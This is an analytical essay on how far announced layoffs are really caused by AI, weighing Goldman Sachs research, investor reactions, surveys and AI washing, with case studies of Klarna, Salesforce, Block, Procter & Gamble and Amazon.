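Economists at Goldman Sachs think the low layoff rate is temporary. In a note of 13 October 2025, David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei said they expected the economy to keep growing with few new jobs, and thought the full effect of AI might not appear until a recession (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Goldman economists on the Gen Z hiring nightmare*). A year later their colleague Joseph Briggs tested this against several decades of data (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*).

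The argument is that reorganising costs a company less in a recession. When orders are plentiful, replacing a department with software risks delays that lose sales. In a recession, the department has less to do, money is short and managers have to cut staff anyway. They start with the jobs they can most easily do without, and don't refill them when orders return.

Briggs's main evidence is the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks, secretaries and machine operators. That share held steady while the economy grew, but it dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not return to its earlier level afterward. Mericle and Mei added that the drops were sharpest when a recession followed a productivity boom, according to Cameron (2026) in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*.

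Briggs also looked at 25 occupations that earlier technologies had hit hard, including typists, travel agents and bank tellers. Employment in them fell by an average of 25% over five years, and by almost 60% among photo processors, according to 赵's *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The losses were larger when the economy was weak, with employment falling by a further 4% for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. A recession that raised unemployment by three points would therefore go with an extra loss of about 12%.

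Goldman Sachs's best-known forecast, that AI could displace up to 9% of workers, comes from the same research. In the past, each 1% rise in productivity due to new technology increased the share of workers leaving or losing their jobs by a total of 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points and reduced hiring by about 0.2 points. The bank expects AI eventually to raise productivity by 15%. Multiplying these effects by 15 gives up to 9% of workers displaced and a further 3% reduction in employment from slower hiring.

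That calculation assumes that a 15% gain would have fifteen times the effect of a 1% gain. The effect could be larger if displaced workers all had to look for jobs at once, or smaller if AI spread slowly enough for people to retire or retrain. The 9% is also a total for the whole transition, not a forecast of unemployment at any one time. In the historical data, the rise in unemployment after each improvement in technology faded after about two years.

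Briggs found that jobs in the 25 occupations disappeared mainly because more people left or lost them, and less because employers hired fewer. The annual rate of departures rose in 19 of the occupations, by 3.8 percentage points on average, while the hiring rate fell in 13, by an average of 0.7 points. By contrast, as of 2026 AI seems to have affected hiring more than layoffs. Either AI is working differently from earlier technologies or it has not yet displaced many people. The second explanation is easy to believe, since Goldman Sachs found that only 23% of US workplaces used AI in any of their regular work.

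In its outlook for 2027, Goldman Sachs forecast economic growth of 2.4%, no recession and one more year of low hiring and few layoffs. It expected AI to displace more people after that. The argument is hard to test for now, because both Goldman Sachs and people who think AI will displace hardly anyone would expect few layoffs as long as the economy keeps growing.

The routine-job figures also have a weakness. Recessions hit factories hard because households and companies put off buying cars and machinery. If some of those factory jobs then moved abroad, routine employment would fall in a recession and stay down even without automation.

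In *Is modern technology responsible for jobless recoveries?*, Graetz and Michaels (2017) test more broadly whether technology explains weak job growth after recessions. In an article for general readers, they report that US employment used to rise by more than five percentage points in the first two years after a recession, but has risen by less than one since the 1990s. If technology were the reason, other rich countries using similar machines should have had similarly weak job growth. Across 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011, however, they found that employment had not recovered more slowly after the recent ones. Industries with more routine work or more robots did no worse than others.

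Their results weaken the claim that automation stops jobs from coming back after a recession. They are weaker evidence on whether companies automate more during a recession, and the data end long before generative AI.

Other sceptics doubt that AI will displace so many people in any economy. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects people to spend more time checking and supervising as AI takes over the core of their work. Richard Hanania, a political writer, argues that managers keep people for reasons other than output, such as loyalty in office disputes or having someone to share the blame. He also points to a May 2025 forecast by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Eighteen months later unemployment was 4.0%, though the forecast runs until 2030.

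Hanania's argument partly fits with Goldman's. A manager can keep surplus staff while profits are high, but a company that is losing money is less willing to keep them.

If Goldman Sachs is right, weak demand and AI can both help explain the same job losses. Suppose an insurer loses customers in a recession, dismisses 200 claims clerks and uses software to do their work when business recovers. Weak demand would explain why the clerks lost their jobs that year, and AI would explain why the insurer never hired them back. The company could truthfully give either reason on the day of the layoffs, and only its later hiring would show how many of the jobs were permanently lost.

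## Why a company might blame AI, or hide it

When a layoff has several causes, the company can choose which one to announce. Oxford Economics suspected that some companies choose AI to please investors. Older studies support part of this argument, since they found that share prices did better after layoffs attributed to efficiency than after those attributed to falling demand. By late 2025, however, investors seemed to distrust the efficiency explanation, and companies also have reasons to keep quiet about AI. Nobody has measured whether employers exaggerate AI's role more often than they hide it, so the brief's judgement that the count of layoffs attributed to AI is more likely too high than too low is plausible but unproven.

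### From greenwashing to AI washing

The term "AI washing" is modelled on "greenwashing", a word from the 1980s for misleading claims that a product or company is good for the environment. In its original sense, AI washing means exaggerating the AI in a product. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) gives the example of a company that relabels rule-based software as "AI-powered". Elsayed argues that both practices work because outsiders find the claims hard to check.

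The term now covers layoffs too, as in Gartner's *A CCO's Guide to Layoff Messaging in the Age of AI*. Gartner sells advice to executives, including on how to announce layoffs.

A company's claim that AI caused a layoff is harder to check than a claim about an AI product. A customer can try out a chatbot, but an outsider would have to know how many people the company would have laid off without AI. Even a company that uses AI heavily can exaggerate how much AI contributed to a layoff.

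### How blaming AI could pay

Managers know far more than shareholders about why they are cutting staff. Shareholders therefore treat a layoff announcement as a signal about the company's future. If sales are falling, profits will probably fall too. If managers hired too many people, they may misjudge other things. But if AI lets the company produce as much with fewer people, profits should rise.

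Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, thinks some companies blame AI to avoid telling investors that they have coped badly with tariffs, lower immigration and uncertain government policy. No chief executive is going to say "Hi, I'm a really bad CEO", Gimbel told Rogelberg (2026), in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*. Peter Cohan, who teaches management at Babson College, called AI "the least bad reason companies can use" in Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it 'AI Washing'?*

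Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 before it announces a layoff and cites AI as the reason. Investors would pay $104 if they knew AI had made the jobs unnecessary, and $96 if they knew sales were falling. They can't tell which is true, so they pay an average of the two prices, weighted by the fraction of companies citing AI that they think are honest.

| Companies citing AI that investors think are honest | Share price after citing AI | What a struggling company gains by citing AI | What an honest company loses because others lie |
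|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | $102 | $6 | $2 |
| 50% | $100 | $4 | $4 |
| 25% | $98 | $2 | $6 |
| 0% | $96 | $0 | $8 |

When investors think only a quarter of the companies are honest, the share price falls by 2% after a company cites AI. A struggling company still does better by citing AI than by admitting that sales are down, which would have lowered its share price by 4%. So a fall in the share price does not show that blaming AI failed, because the price might have fallen further after an honest admission.

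The example also assumes that lying costs nothing. If the risk of exposure reduced the value of each share by $3, blaming AI would still benefit a company when investors trusted half of the companies, but not when they trusted only a quarter. Listed companies do face this risk. David Shargel, a lawyer at Bracewell, warned that companies could face "serious repercussions" if financial regulators thought they had misled shareholders (Bracewell, 2026). He added that employees usually know how much AI their employer uses, so they are likely to notice a false explanation.

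Investors should trust the AI explanation less as more struggling companies use it. They can also judge it by what the company does later, such as rehiring for the same jobs. The Week's *Companies are increasingly AI washing* reported a prediction by Forrester, a technology research and advisory firm, that companies would quietly reverse more than half of the layoffs they attributed to AI. Stan (2026), in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*, reported that by August 2026 Forrester was saying 55% of employers regretted cutting jobs for AI. Forrester expected many of the replacement jobs to be abroad or at lower pay. If companies do rehire quietly, investors will be slow to find out which explanations were false.

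### What share prices showed before AI

Economists usually measure investors' reactions with an event study. They estimate how a company's shares normally move with the stock market, then compare that with how the shares moved around the announcement. If the market rises by 1% and a share that normally rises by the same amount falls by 0.5%, the "excess return" is −1.5%.

In *The Changing Relationship Between Job Loss Announcements and Stock Prices*, Farber and Hallock (2008) measured stock returns around 4,273 layoff announcements that the Wall Street Journal reported between 1970 and 1999. All came from companies that had been in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, at some point in those years. The average excess return over the three days around an announcement was −0.3%.

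| Decade | Average excess return | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | −0.59% | 0.11 |
| 1980s | −0.24% | 0.12 |
| 1990s | −0.06% | 0.15 |

By the 1990s the average share-price reaction to layoff announcements was indistinguishable from zero. Share prices fell more when companies blamed weak demand than when they gave other reasons, and over time companies blamed weak demand less often and cited restructuring and costs more. But Farber and Hallock found that changes in the stated reasons, industry and other features of the layoffs explained almost none of why the reaction became milder.

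Palmon, Sun and Tang (1997), in *Layoff Announcements*, found that share prices rose when companies said they were cutting jobs to become more efficient and fell when companies cited declining demand. *Layoff announcements and employment guarantee announcements*, which covers 154 companies in 1993 and 1994, reports that prices fell whether companies acted ahead of trouble or in response to it, but fell less when they acted ahead. It also reports that shares fell when companies promised not to lay people off, perhaps because investors wanted managers to stay free to cut costs.

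These results fit the signalling argument, because a company's shares did better when it gave a flattering reason. They don't show that a false reason would have worked as well. Companies that cited efficiency may really have been in better shape, and investors may have known that from the companies' accounts. To isolate the effect of the explanation, a researcher would need to compare companies in the same condition that gave different explanations.

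The evidence is weaker still for over-hiring. Wang (2023), a bachelor's thesis, found that technology companies' shares tended to rise when the companies announced layoffs, and suggested over-hiring as one possible reason. Investors can see a company's headcount in its annual report, so they may already know that it has too many people and welcome the cuts. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, told Knowledge at Wharton that research supports layoffs more when a company has spare capacity than when it is only trying to raise profits. By that reasoning, "we hired too many people" could be better news for shareholders than a vague promise of efficiency, though it would still embarrass the managers who did the hiring.

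### Phantom layoffs

Companies can also announce layoffs that never happen. Cappelli told Lichtenberg about research on "phantom layoffs", which companies announced because share prices tended to rise on news of job cuts. Cappelli said that a few decades ago investors noticed that companies were not carrying out the cuts, and that prices then stopped rising on such news.

That history fits poorly with Farber and Hallock's figures. In their data, the average share price reaction to layoffs was most negative in the 1970s and then moved towards zero, so investors had no general reward to withdraw. Prices may have risen for a narrower group of companies, such as those making the efficiency layoffs that Palmon and colleagues studied. Cappelli was describing other people's research in an interview, and phantom layoffs may have been less common than the story suggests.

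Cappelli saw a similar problem with AI layoffs. Headlines cite AI as the cause, but often the company has said only that it expects AI to cover the work. "They're just hoping," Cappelli said, and they say it because they think investors want to hear it. A company can safely announce what it expects AI to do several years from now, because nobody can prove it wrong at the time. Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts planned layoffs, so a phantom AI layoff would raise its total even if nobody lost a job.

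### How investors reacted in 2025 and 2026

Goldman Sachs found in late 2025 that investors no longer welcomed flattering explanations for layoffs. *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* (Clifford, 2025) describes how the bank's analysts matched recent layoff announcements with companies' earnings reports and share prices. Most of the increase in layoffs came from companies that gave harmless-sounding reasons, such as restructuring made possible by automation. Their shares fell by an average of 2%, and by more when the company cited restructuring. HR Grapevine's *Companies who cut jobs for 'efficiency' underperforming market rivals, Goldman finds* (2025) instead gives the figure as 2% below the wider market, which would mean a fall of only about 1% if the market rose by 1% over the period.

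The analysts thought investors did not believe the companies. Companies announcing layoffs had faster growth in debt, interest costs and capital spending than similar companies in their industries, and slower growth in profits. Financial strain may therefore have been the real reason for the cuts. This is some of the best evidence that companies were giving flattering reasons for layoffs, though it covers automation and restructuring in general, not only AI. Some of the extra capital spending may have gone to AI, in which case AI contributed to the layoffs through its cost.

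Mark Ma, an academic who studies how technology changes business, described an analysis of hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by listed US companies over five years (*90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity*, Fortune, 2026). The average stock return after the layoff announcements was close to zero. Shares in Block, a payments company, jumped, but in more than half of cases the reaction was negative or close to zero.

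CNBC's tally of 23 companies that tied layoffs to AI attracted more attention but is weaker evidence. By 15 May 2026, 13 of them were trading below their price on the day of the announcement, according to Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI Are Now Trading* (2026). If each share had an even chance of rising or falling, at least 13 of 23 would be down about one time in three. The often-repeated average fall of 25% applies only to the 13 that fell. The figures are also not adjusted for movements in the wider market, and a share price can fall over several months for many reasons besides a layoff.

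In the published accounts, none of this research compares layoffs blamed on AI with layoffs blamed on weak demand in the same period. Testing the brief's claim requires that comparison, because the brief said only that AI sounds better than the alternatives. A share-price reaction near zero could mean that blaming AI doesn't help a company, or that it prevents a fall of several per cent.

Executives may also blame AI because they wrongly think investors will reward it, or because they want to impress other executives. Clifford quoted a Fortune colleague, Geoff Colvin, who wrote that having fewer employees was becoming "a badge of honor" among the heads of large companies. J.P. Gownder, an analyst at Forrester, told The Daily Upside that blaming AI makes a company look "so ahead of the curve" that it no longer needs as many people.

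### What managers and insiders admit

The most direct evidence of AI washing comes from a survey of 1,000 American hiring managers by Resume.org, a résumé-writing website. NJBIA, a New Jersey business association, reports that 59% of them said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than money problems.

Managers who emphasise AI may be describing a real effect. In the same survey, HRTech Edge reported, 9% of managers said AI had fully replaced some jobs, 45% said it had partly reduced the need for new hires, and 45% said it had made little or no difference to staffing. If the same managers answered both questions, at least 4% of them must be in both the 59% who emphasised AI and the 45% who reported little or no difference, and as many as 45% could be. The survey is therefore consistent with both rare and widespread AI washing.

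Hiring managers also rarely write large companies' statements to investors, and "stakeholders" can include employees and customers. The question covered hiring freezes as well as layoffs. Resume.org sells a service to worried jobseekers, so it benefits when journalists report a striking result.

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said in February 2026 that some companies were "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do". He also thought AI was really displacing some workers, though he did not know the proportions (Fortune, 2026), and he expected more real displacement over time (Capacity, 2026). OpenAI has conflicting interests here, because it wants customers to believe that its products save labour but does not want to be blamed for every layoff. Altman's remark is good evidence that people in the industry take AI washing seriously, but it does not show how common the practice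 is.

### Reasons to keep quiet about AI

Besides investors, a company's explanation for layoffs reaches employees, unions, customers and politicians, many of whom dislike AI layoffs more than ordinary ones. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from August 2025, which Rogelberg cited, 71% of Americans feared that AI would cost people their jobs permanently. A bank that closes a call centre may get more press coverage and political scrutiny if it says a chatbot is taking over than if it says it is cutting costs.

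A company might also hide AI's role in layoffs to protect morale. Ma's team also studied millions of employees' Glassdoor reviews and found that comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews as a whole. Companies whose employees felt better about AI tended to be more productive. Ma believes that AI layoffs make the remaining staff resent the technology and get less out of it. The cause and effect could also be reversed, since well-run companies may introduce AI more carefully. Still, a manager who shares Ma's view has good reason to describe layoffs as "restructuring" and not mention AI.

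A union can also use an employer's statements about AI against it. Hollywood writers carried signs denouncing AI during their 2023 strike, and a studio that publicly credited AI with replacing writers would have strengthened their case. An employer may also worry that admitting to automation will lead to new regulation or reveal to competitors what it has automated.

Vague wording is also legally safer, because "restructuring" is true of almost any layoff and a specific claim about AI could turn out to be false. SoftwareSeni reported that none of 162 companies had ticked the AI box on a New York State layoff form. Amazon's chief executive predicted in June 2025 that AI would shrink its office workforce, but the company blamed bureaucracy when it later cut more than 30,000 jobs. Either explanation may be right, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

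Many laid-off workers suspect that their employers are hiding AI's role in their dismissal. Resume Genius, which sells résumé-writing software, surveyed 1,000 Americans who had lost their jobs in the previous two years. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *53% of Laid-Off Workers Believe AI Played a Role* (2026), 53% thought AI had contributed. Employers had confirmed this to 22%, and the other 31% only suspected it. People Matters reported that employers had most often cited cost-cutting (37%) or restructuring (31%), while 15% of workers said their employer had told them AI had replaced or eliminated their job.

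Workers can't observe executives' reasons any better than investors can, so the 31% may reflect what people read in the news. The answers about what employers said are more useful. Even 15% is far higher than the share of all US dismissals that employers publicly attribute to AI, which was below 1% in both 2025 and 2026. The survey sample may have been unrepresentative, for example with too many workers from offices and technology companies, or employers may cite AI to staff in private much more often than they do in public.

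### Is the count too high or too low?

The count of job cuts attributed to AI is too high if companies wrongly blame AI for more cuts than the number AI caused but they explain with other reasons. Employers attribute many more cuts to other causes than to AI, so hiding AI's role in a small share of those cuts can cancel out AI washing in a large share of the cuts blamed on AI.

In the first eleven months of 2025, employers outside government attributed 54,694 announced job cuts to AI and about 808,000 to other causes, assuming that government employers hardly ever cited AI. If half of the cuts attributed to AI were AI washing, the AI count would be about 27,000 too high. Companies would only have to hide AI's role in one in 30 of the other cuts to offset that. The table shows the share that would offset several rates of AI washing.

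| AI-attributed cuts that were really due to other causes | Hidden AI cuts needed to balance them, 2025 | Hidden AI cuts needed to balance them, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4% of other cuts | 5.4% of other cuts |
| 50% | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| 80% | 5.4% | 21.6% |

For 2025, the year Oxford Economics was writing about, its judgement holds only if companies rarely hid AI's role in layoffs. If they hid it in more than about one in 18 of the cuts not attributed to AI, the count of AI cuts would be too low, even if four in five of those counted were AI washing. The judgement is easier to defend for 2026, because employers blamed AI for more cuts and other causes for fewer. If half of the AI-attributed cuts were mislabelled, companies would have had to hide AI's role in about one in seven of the others to offset this.

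The motive to impress investors is also strongest at companies that sell shares. A family-owned manufacturer or a charity has less to gain from doing so, but may still fear angering its staff. Large listed companies make many of the announcements that Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts, which supports Oxford Economics' argument.

A company can also sincerely blame AI for layoffs before AI has replaced anyone. Tom's Hardware's *Claimed 1,100% increase in AI-driven layoffs in 2025 might be misleading* describes a December 2025 Harvard Business Review survey in which more than 600 of just over 1,000 executives said they had cut jobs because of what they expected AI to do. Only 2% said they had made large cuts because of AI they were already using. Many layoffs are therefore hard to class as truly or falsely attributed to AI, since an executive who sincerely expects it to take over the work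 is not lying to investors.

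## What companies mean when they cite AI

A company that cites AI for a job cut may mean that AI already does the work, that managers expect it to, or that the company needs the money for AI. The company may also have decided on the cut for other reasons and mentioned AI in the announcement. The best evidence that AI took over work comes from Klarna and Salesforce, where the work was answering customers' questions. The cuts at Block, Procter & Gamble and Amazon combine managers' expectations of AI, AI budgets and ordinary cost-cutting, and the companies' public statements don't separate them.

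### Four meanings

An insurer might dismiss 50 of its 100 claims clerks and cite AI. If its software already handles half the claims, the cut is displacement. If the insurer has bought the software but it does not work yet, the cut is anticipatory, because managers are acting on what they expect AI to do.

The insurer may instead dismiss 50 clerks, who cost $80,000 a year each, to free up $4 million a year for an AI project. The software doesn't process claims, so the remaining clerks work harder or customers wait longer. Or the insurer may have lost half its customers and would have dismissed the clerks even without AI. Citing AI as the reason would then be AI washing.

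AI is the reason the clerks lose their jobs in every version except AI washing. It takes over their work only in displacement, the one version Oxford Economics denied was happening on a large scale.

| Meaning | Evidence at the time of the cut | What should happen later |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | AI is in use and handles a measurable share of the affected team's work | The company serves as many customers as before and seldom refills the jobs |
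| Anticipation | AI is on order, in trials or part of a plan | The jobs stay empty if the AI works; the company rehires if it doesn't |
| Paying for AI | AI spending is rising and money is tight; the cuts may hit teams that don't use AI | Remaining staff take on the work, or the company drops it |
| AI washing | Sales are falling or the company has surplus staff; the affected team uses little AI | Staffing follows sales, whatever happens to the AI |

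No single piece of this evidence is enough to show what a company means when it cites AI. Rehiring can mean that the AI failed, but a company that cut jobs because of weak sales will also rehire when sales recover. Earlier growth in headcount suggests overstaffing, but an overstaffed company can also be using AI well. One cut can also fit several meanings, as when managers dismiss people partly to pay for software they expect to do the work later.

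### Klarna's 700 agents

Oxford Economics used Klarna as its cautionary example, describing a company that planned to reverse some of 700 job cuts linked to AI. The figure of 700 was originally Klarna's estimate of how much work its AI assistant did, not a count of job cuts. In February 2024, Klarna (2024) announced that its customer service assistant, built with OpenAI, had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. These made up two-thirds of its customer service chats, which Klarna equated to the work of 700 full-time agents.

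The estimate is plausible. It implies about 3,300 conversations per agent per month, or 150 per working day. Klarna said customers had previously needed 11 minutes to sort out a problem, so an agent would have had to handle three or four chats at once, which is demanding but possible. The estimate is too high if customers asked the assistant questions they would not have waited in a queue to ask an agent.

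Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, later said that nobody had lost a job. According to the trade news site Customer Experience Dive, the agents worked for outside customer service companies, and when Klarna stopped using some of the agents, they moved on to other work. Klarna may not know what became of all of them, because it did not employ them. But that also means Klarna did not dismiss 700 of its own employees and then have to rehire them.

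The reversal was also small at first. In May 2025 Siemiatkowski admitted that focusing too much on cost had produced "lower quality", and announced a new group of human agents who would work from home and choose their own hours. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) reported that two had started. Klarna hoped these agents would eventually replace the few thousand it still outsourced, which would not take any work back from the assistant. By February 2026 Klarna claimed the assistant could do the work of 800 agents, according to Fortune (2026).

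Customer service at Klarna is therefore a fairly good case of displacement, though mostly of contractors. The company's own workforce is a harder case.

| Date | Klarna employees |
|---|---|
| 2021 peak | about 7,000 |
| End of 2022 | 5,527 |
| End of 2023 | 4,352 |
| End of 2024 | 3,422 |
| End of 2025 | about 2,800 |

When Klarna filed to go public, it attributed the decline in its workforce since 2022 to a "strategic decision to reduce our overall headcount" and to efficiency gained by using AI, Banking Dive reported. But about 2,650 of the 4,200 jobs lost between the 2021 peak and the end of 2025 had gone by the end of 2023, before Klarna's AI assistant went live in early 2024. Those earlier losses include a layoff of 700 employees in 2022, which TechRadar pointed out was unrelated to the 700 agents whose work Klarna said the assistant was doing.

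Klarna had financial reasons to shrink in those early years. It was losing money, and investors cut its valuation from $45.6 billion to $6.7 billion in about a year. It stopped hiring in September 2023 and let its workforce shrink as people left, according to The Star's *Sweden's Klarna says AI chatbots help shrink headcount* (2024).

Weak demand is a poor explanation for what happened afterwards. In its results for the end of 2025, Klarna reported that revenue had risen by 104% since the end of 2022 while headcount had fallen by 49%. AI probably helped the company grow without refilling jobs, but the headcount excludes the outsourced agents, so moving more work to outside companies would also have made Klarna look more productive.

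Siemiatkowski expects Klarna to have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030 without layoffs, because about 20% of staff leave each year. If Klarna hired nobody, its workforce would fall from 3,000 to below 2,000 in two years, so it could hire a good deal and still meet the target. Klarna could therefore lose another third of its jobs without announcing a job cut.

### Salesforce's support staff

Of the five companies, Salesforce makes the strongest claim that AI displaced workers. In a podcast interview in late summer 2025, Marc Benioff said that the company had cut its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because "I need less heads". Salesforce had put Agentforce, the AI agent it sells to other businesses, on its own help website in October 2024. Benioff said that by the time of the interview, AI was handling about half of the conversations with customers.

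The timing is consistent with AI causing the cuts, since the AI was working before Benioff announced them. The numbers also roughly match, since AI handled half the conversations and staff fell by 44%. But simple questions are the easiest to automate. If each conversation that AI took over would have needed only half as much of a person's time as the others, AI removed a third of the work, which would account for 3,000 of the 4,000 job cuts. The other 1,000 would need a different explanation, such as tighter budgets or earlier overstaffing.

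Salesforce said it no longer needed to replace support engineers who left, and that it had moved hundreds of employees to jobs in areas such as sales. Fewer than 4,000 people therefore lost their jobs in the reduction of 4,000.

Benioff also had a commercial interest in the claim, since saying that Agentforce replaced 4,000 of his company's own staff helps sell Agentforce to customers. That interest is a reason to doubt the size of the effect more than its existence, because the company was plainly using the AI and current AI can do part of the work of customer support.

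### Block's two explanations

Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, announced a much larger cut relative to its size. On 26 February 2026, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders it would lay off more than 4,000 of its 10,000-plus employees. "Intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company," Dorsey wrote, according to Fortune (2026).

Less than three weeks earlier, *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) had reported a smaller round of cuts intended to improve efficiency. AI can't have taken over another third of Block's work in the meantime. The second explanation could still be true, though, because managers may already have been planning the larger cut in early February. *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) also reports that Block's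 earlier rounds had often been tied to annual performance.

Block was using AI, including Goose, a tool it had built to help it run more efficiently. Dorsey also described a feature that gives Square's sellers advice on menus and staffing, Payments Dive reported. That feature is for customers and would not by itself replace Block's employees. Neither example shows AI doing the work of 4,000 people.

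Dorsey didn't credit AI alone either. The post announcing the cuts described AI tools "paired with smaller and flatter teams", and the shareholder letter emphasised clearer accountability and fewer priorities, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A company that removes a layer of managers and drops some projects needs fewer people even without AI.

Over-hiring is a serious alternative explanation for Block's layoffs. The company's annual reports show about 3,800 employees at the end of 2019 and about 13,000 at the end of 2023. The layoffs left roughly 6,000, still over 50% more than in 2019. Mason reported in *Jack Dorsey's Block slashes nearly half its staff in AI bet* that the company had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged. Dorsey denied that "trouble" had prompted the decision and said growth was accelerating, but a growing company can still have too many staff.

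Block probably made the cut more because it expected AI to do the work than because AI was already doing it. Dorsey was betting that a company half the size could do as much with tools it was still building. It is unclear how much of the cut would have happened without AI. It would help to know which teams lost people, how much of their work Goose was doing in February, and how many of the jobs Block has refilled.

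Dorsey also predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year and make similar changes. Nine months later, American employers were dismissing about 1% of their workers a month, slightly less than before the prediction.

### Procter & Gamble's plan for 2030

Procter & Gamble, which makes household goods, said at its investor day on 19 November 2026 that it would cut its product-supply workforce, including contractors, by 20% to 30% by 2030. Product supply covers making the goods and moving them to shops. Most of the cut is still to come.

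P&G did not say how many jobs were at risk. Sellers (2026), in *P&G's automation push puts up to 30% of supply jobs at risk*, estimated 10,000 to 15,000 from the company's manufacturing workforce. P&G had earlier said that the affected areas had 52,000 employees in 35 countries, according to trend's *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026). Cutting 20% to 30% of those jobs would eliminate 10,400 to 15,600, before counting contractors.

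The top of that range is very close to the 15,790 job cuts that Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded in November for Ohio, P&G's home state. If Challenger recorded the plan at its maximum, its US count for that month included many jobs in other countries.

P&G attributed the cuts to the cost of its supply chain. Luc Reynaert, the chief product supply officer, expected savings of $1.8 billion a year, partly from the smaller workforce, according to Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026). If all the savings came from the 15,600 jobs, they would average about $115,000 a job, which is high for a workforce spread over 35 countries. A good part must come from elsewhere, such as contractors, materials or transport.

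It is also unclear how much of the plan involves AI. Reynaert spoke of automation, and P&G described a network that would sense demand in real time and adjust supply to match. Software that forecasts detergent sales by region may well use AI, but a machine that stacks boxes may not. According to Blumenfeld, Andy Challenger attributed part of November's rise in job cuts to companies "reorganizing around automation and AI", which covers both kinds of technology. Using the November count to measure what chatbots and AI agents can do would therefore probably overstate their abilities.

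P&G has been digitising and automating its supply chain for several years, so some displacement has probably already happened, but the 2030 target is mainly anticipatory. P&G has not said which plants, countries or kinds of job it will cut. It may not need many layoffs. If about 5% of the workforce left each year and was not replaced, the workforce would shrink by 20% in four years, or by 30% if the rate were 8.5%.

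P&G also faced rising costs, and expected more expensive commodities to reduce its after-tax profit by about $1.4 billion in the 2027 financial year. Brian Jacobsen, chief economic strategist at Annex Wealth Management, questioned how much of the company's promised savings would be new efficiency and how much would only offset energy and freight costs. Weak sales are a less likely cause, because sales excluding acquisitions and currency effects grew by 4% in the latest quarter.

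P&G had already announced in June 2025 that it would cut up to 7,000, or about 15%, of its non-manufacturing jobs over two years (P&G 2025). It wanted broader jobs and smaller teams, and digitisation and automation were one of several means to that end. The company might therefore have looked for savings in its plants even without recent AI, though perhaps not savings this large.

### Cutting wages to pay for AI

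Oxford Economics raised the possibility that companies cut jobs to pay for AI. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East described this as moving money from wages to technology.

Suppose a company has $100 million in annual revenue, spends $60 million on wages and $30 million on everything else, and has led investors to expect a profit of $10 million. It then signs an AI contract for $3 million a year. If the AI does not yet raise sales or save time, profit will fall to $7 million. The company can restore the $10 million profit by laying off 30 employees who cost $100,000 each.

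The AI contract is a cause of the 30 job losses, because without it the company would not have needed the money, but nobody has automated those jobs. The company would have faced the same choice if it had spent $3 million on a new office. It can choose whom to dismiss without considering what AI can do, and it may close a small regional team because that is the easiest saving to make.

A company pays for a data centre at once, but its accountants spread the cost over the years it will use the equipment. If it buys $10 billion of servers and expects them to last five years, its cash falls by $10 billion this year, while its profit falls by $2 billion a year for five years. Saving $2 billion a year on wages would offset the whole fall in profit but only a fifth of this year's fall in cash. How much layoffs help to offset AI spending therefore depends on whether managers are worried about profit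 or cash.

Amazon announced about 14,000 office job cuts on 28 October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. If each job cost $200,000 a year in pay and benefits, an assumed figure, the cuts would save $6 billion a year. In February, Amazon forecast capital spending of about $200 billion for 2026, much of it for AI. The savings would cover 3% of that, so they could not have financed Amazon's data centres.

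They look much larger beside Amazon's free cash flow, the money it had left after its investments. That fell from about $38 billion in 2024 to about $11 billion in 2025, mainly because the company spent much more on property and equipment. An extra $6 billion a year would matter to managers who wanted to slow the fall.

Beth Galetti, who heads human resources at Amazon, told employees that the company was making the October cuts to reduce bureaucracy and shift resources to its "biggest bets", and called AI the most transformative technology since the internet. Two days later Andy Jassy, the chief executive, told analysts that the cuts were "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least". He blamed the layers of management that Amazon had added while growing quickly.

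Jassy's explanation is evidence against both displacement and cutting jobs to pay for AI, but it is also the one that would upset employees least. Galetti's remark about shifting resources suggests that the cuts did help pay for AI. Amazon may also have cut jobs in anticipation of AI's effects, since Jassy had told staff in June 2025 that AI would shrink the office workforce over the next few years. Amazon then had more than 1,000 generative AI tools built or in development, but that number is weak evidence of how much work they were doing.

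Most likely, Amazon had too many layers of management, and its AI spending made removing them more urgent. The public record doesn't show how many of the 30,000 jobs would have survived if Amazon had spent less on AI. Internal budgets might, for example by showing that managers had to meet savings targets set when the company raised its AI spending.

The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that unemployment rose more in sectors that use more AI. AI could have displaced workers in those sectors, but companies there could also have cut jobs to pay for heavy AI spending. Goldman Sachs found that companies announcing layoffs had faster growth in capital spending and debt, which fits the spending explanation too, although Goldman did not separate AI from other investment.

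Job cuts made to pay for AI may not be permanent. If the AI project fails and the company cancels it, the company can spend the money on wages again. If the project succeeds, the AI may take over the laid-off workers' jobs, and the company won't need to replace them.

### How common are anticipatory cuts?

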